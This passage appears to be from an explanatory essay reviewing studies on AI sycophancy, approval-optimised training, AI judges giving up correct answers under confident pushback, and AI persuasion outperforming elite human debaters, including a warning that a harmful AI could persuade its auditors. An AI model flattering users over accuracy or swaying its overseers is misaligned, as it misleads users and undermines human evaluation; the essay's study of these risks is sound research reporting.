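Im's judge may have passed the cancelled reservation partly because the conversation went so smoothly. People can also prefer an assistant for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one AI model using different instructions. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to flatter the user to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions. They first asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user keep pressing for a wrong answer. The accurate version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6 per cent and the most flattering one 8.7 per cent.

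About 400 people then each used one of the four versions, either to discuss a policy question or to get advice on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, so an evaluator who ranked the four by user satisfaction would have put the most accurate one last. The flattering versions were less accurate than the ordinary one but about as popular.

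One weakness of the comparison is that Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate questions. The users mostly discussed opinions or emails, so they had few factual errors to notice. They might have rated the flattering versions lower if they had relied on them for facts and been harmed by the errors.

Developers can also train a system directly to win approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model to write product descriptions using feedback from a simulated audience. Real people then compared its descriptions with the original model's and chose the one that made them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. Since they were not asked to judge accuracy, an inaccurate description could win.

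AI judges have a similar weakness. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models often gave up their answers, right or wrong, when a user disagreed casually but confidently. They corrected their mistakes more reliably when judging the competing answers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can persuade people. In its experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved them 4.6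 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

These experiments clearly identify a more capable persuader and measure its lead in points. The ground truth about persuasion is whether people change their minds, and the researchers measured that. But political positions like these have no established right answers, so the experiments cannot show whether the AI systems would have been as persuasive when arguing for something false. That question matters more to a judge of a debate between AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with harmful aims could use persuasion to sway the people auditing it.

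AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. Forty-three of the debaters later spent eight hours practising against the AI system that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. Their slight improvement could be due to chance, and they still lost by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over these coached debaters disappeared. An auditor could impose the same limits on an AI system under review, but would then also receive less of any true evidence it could provide.
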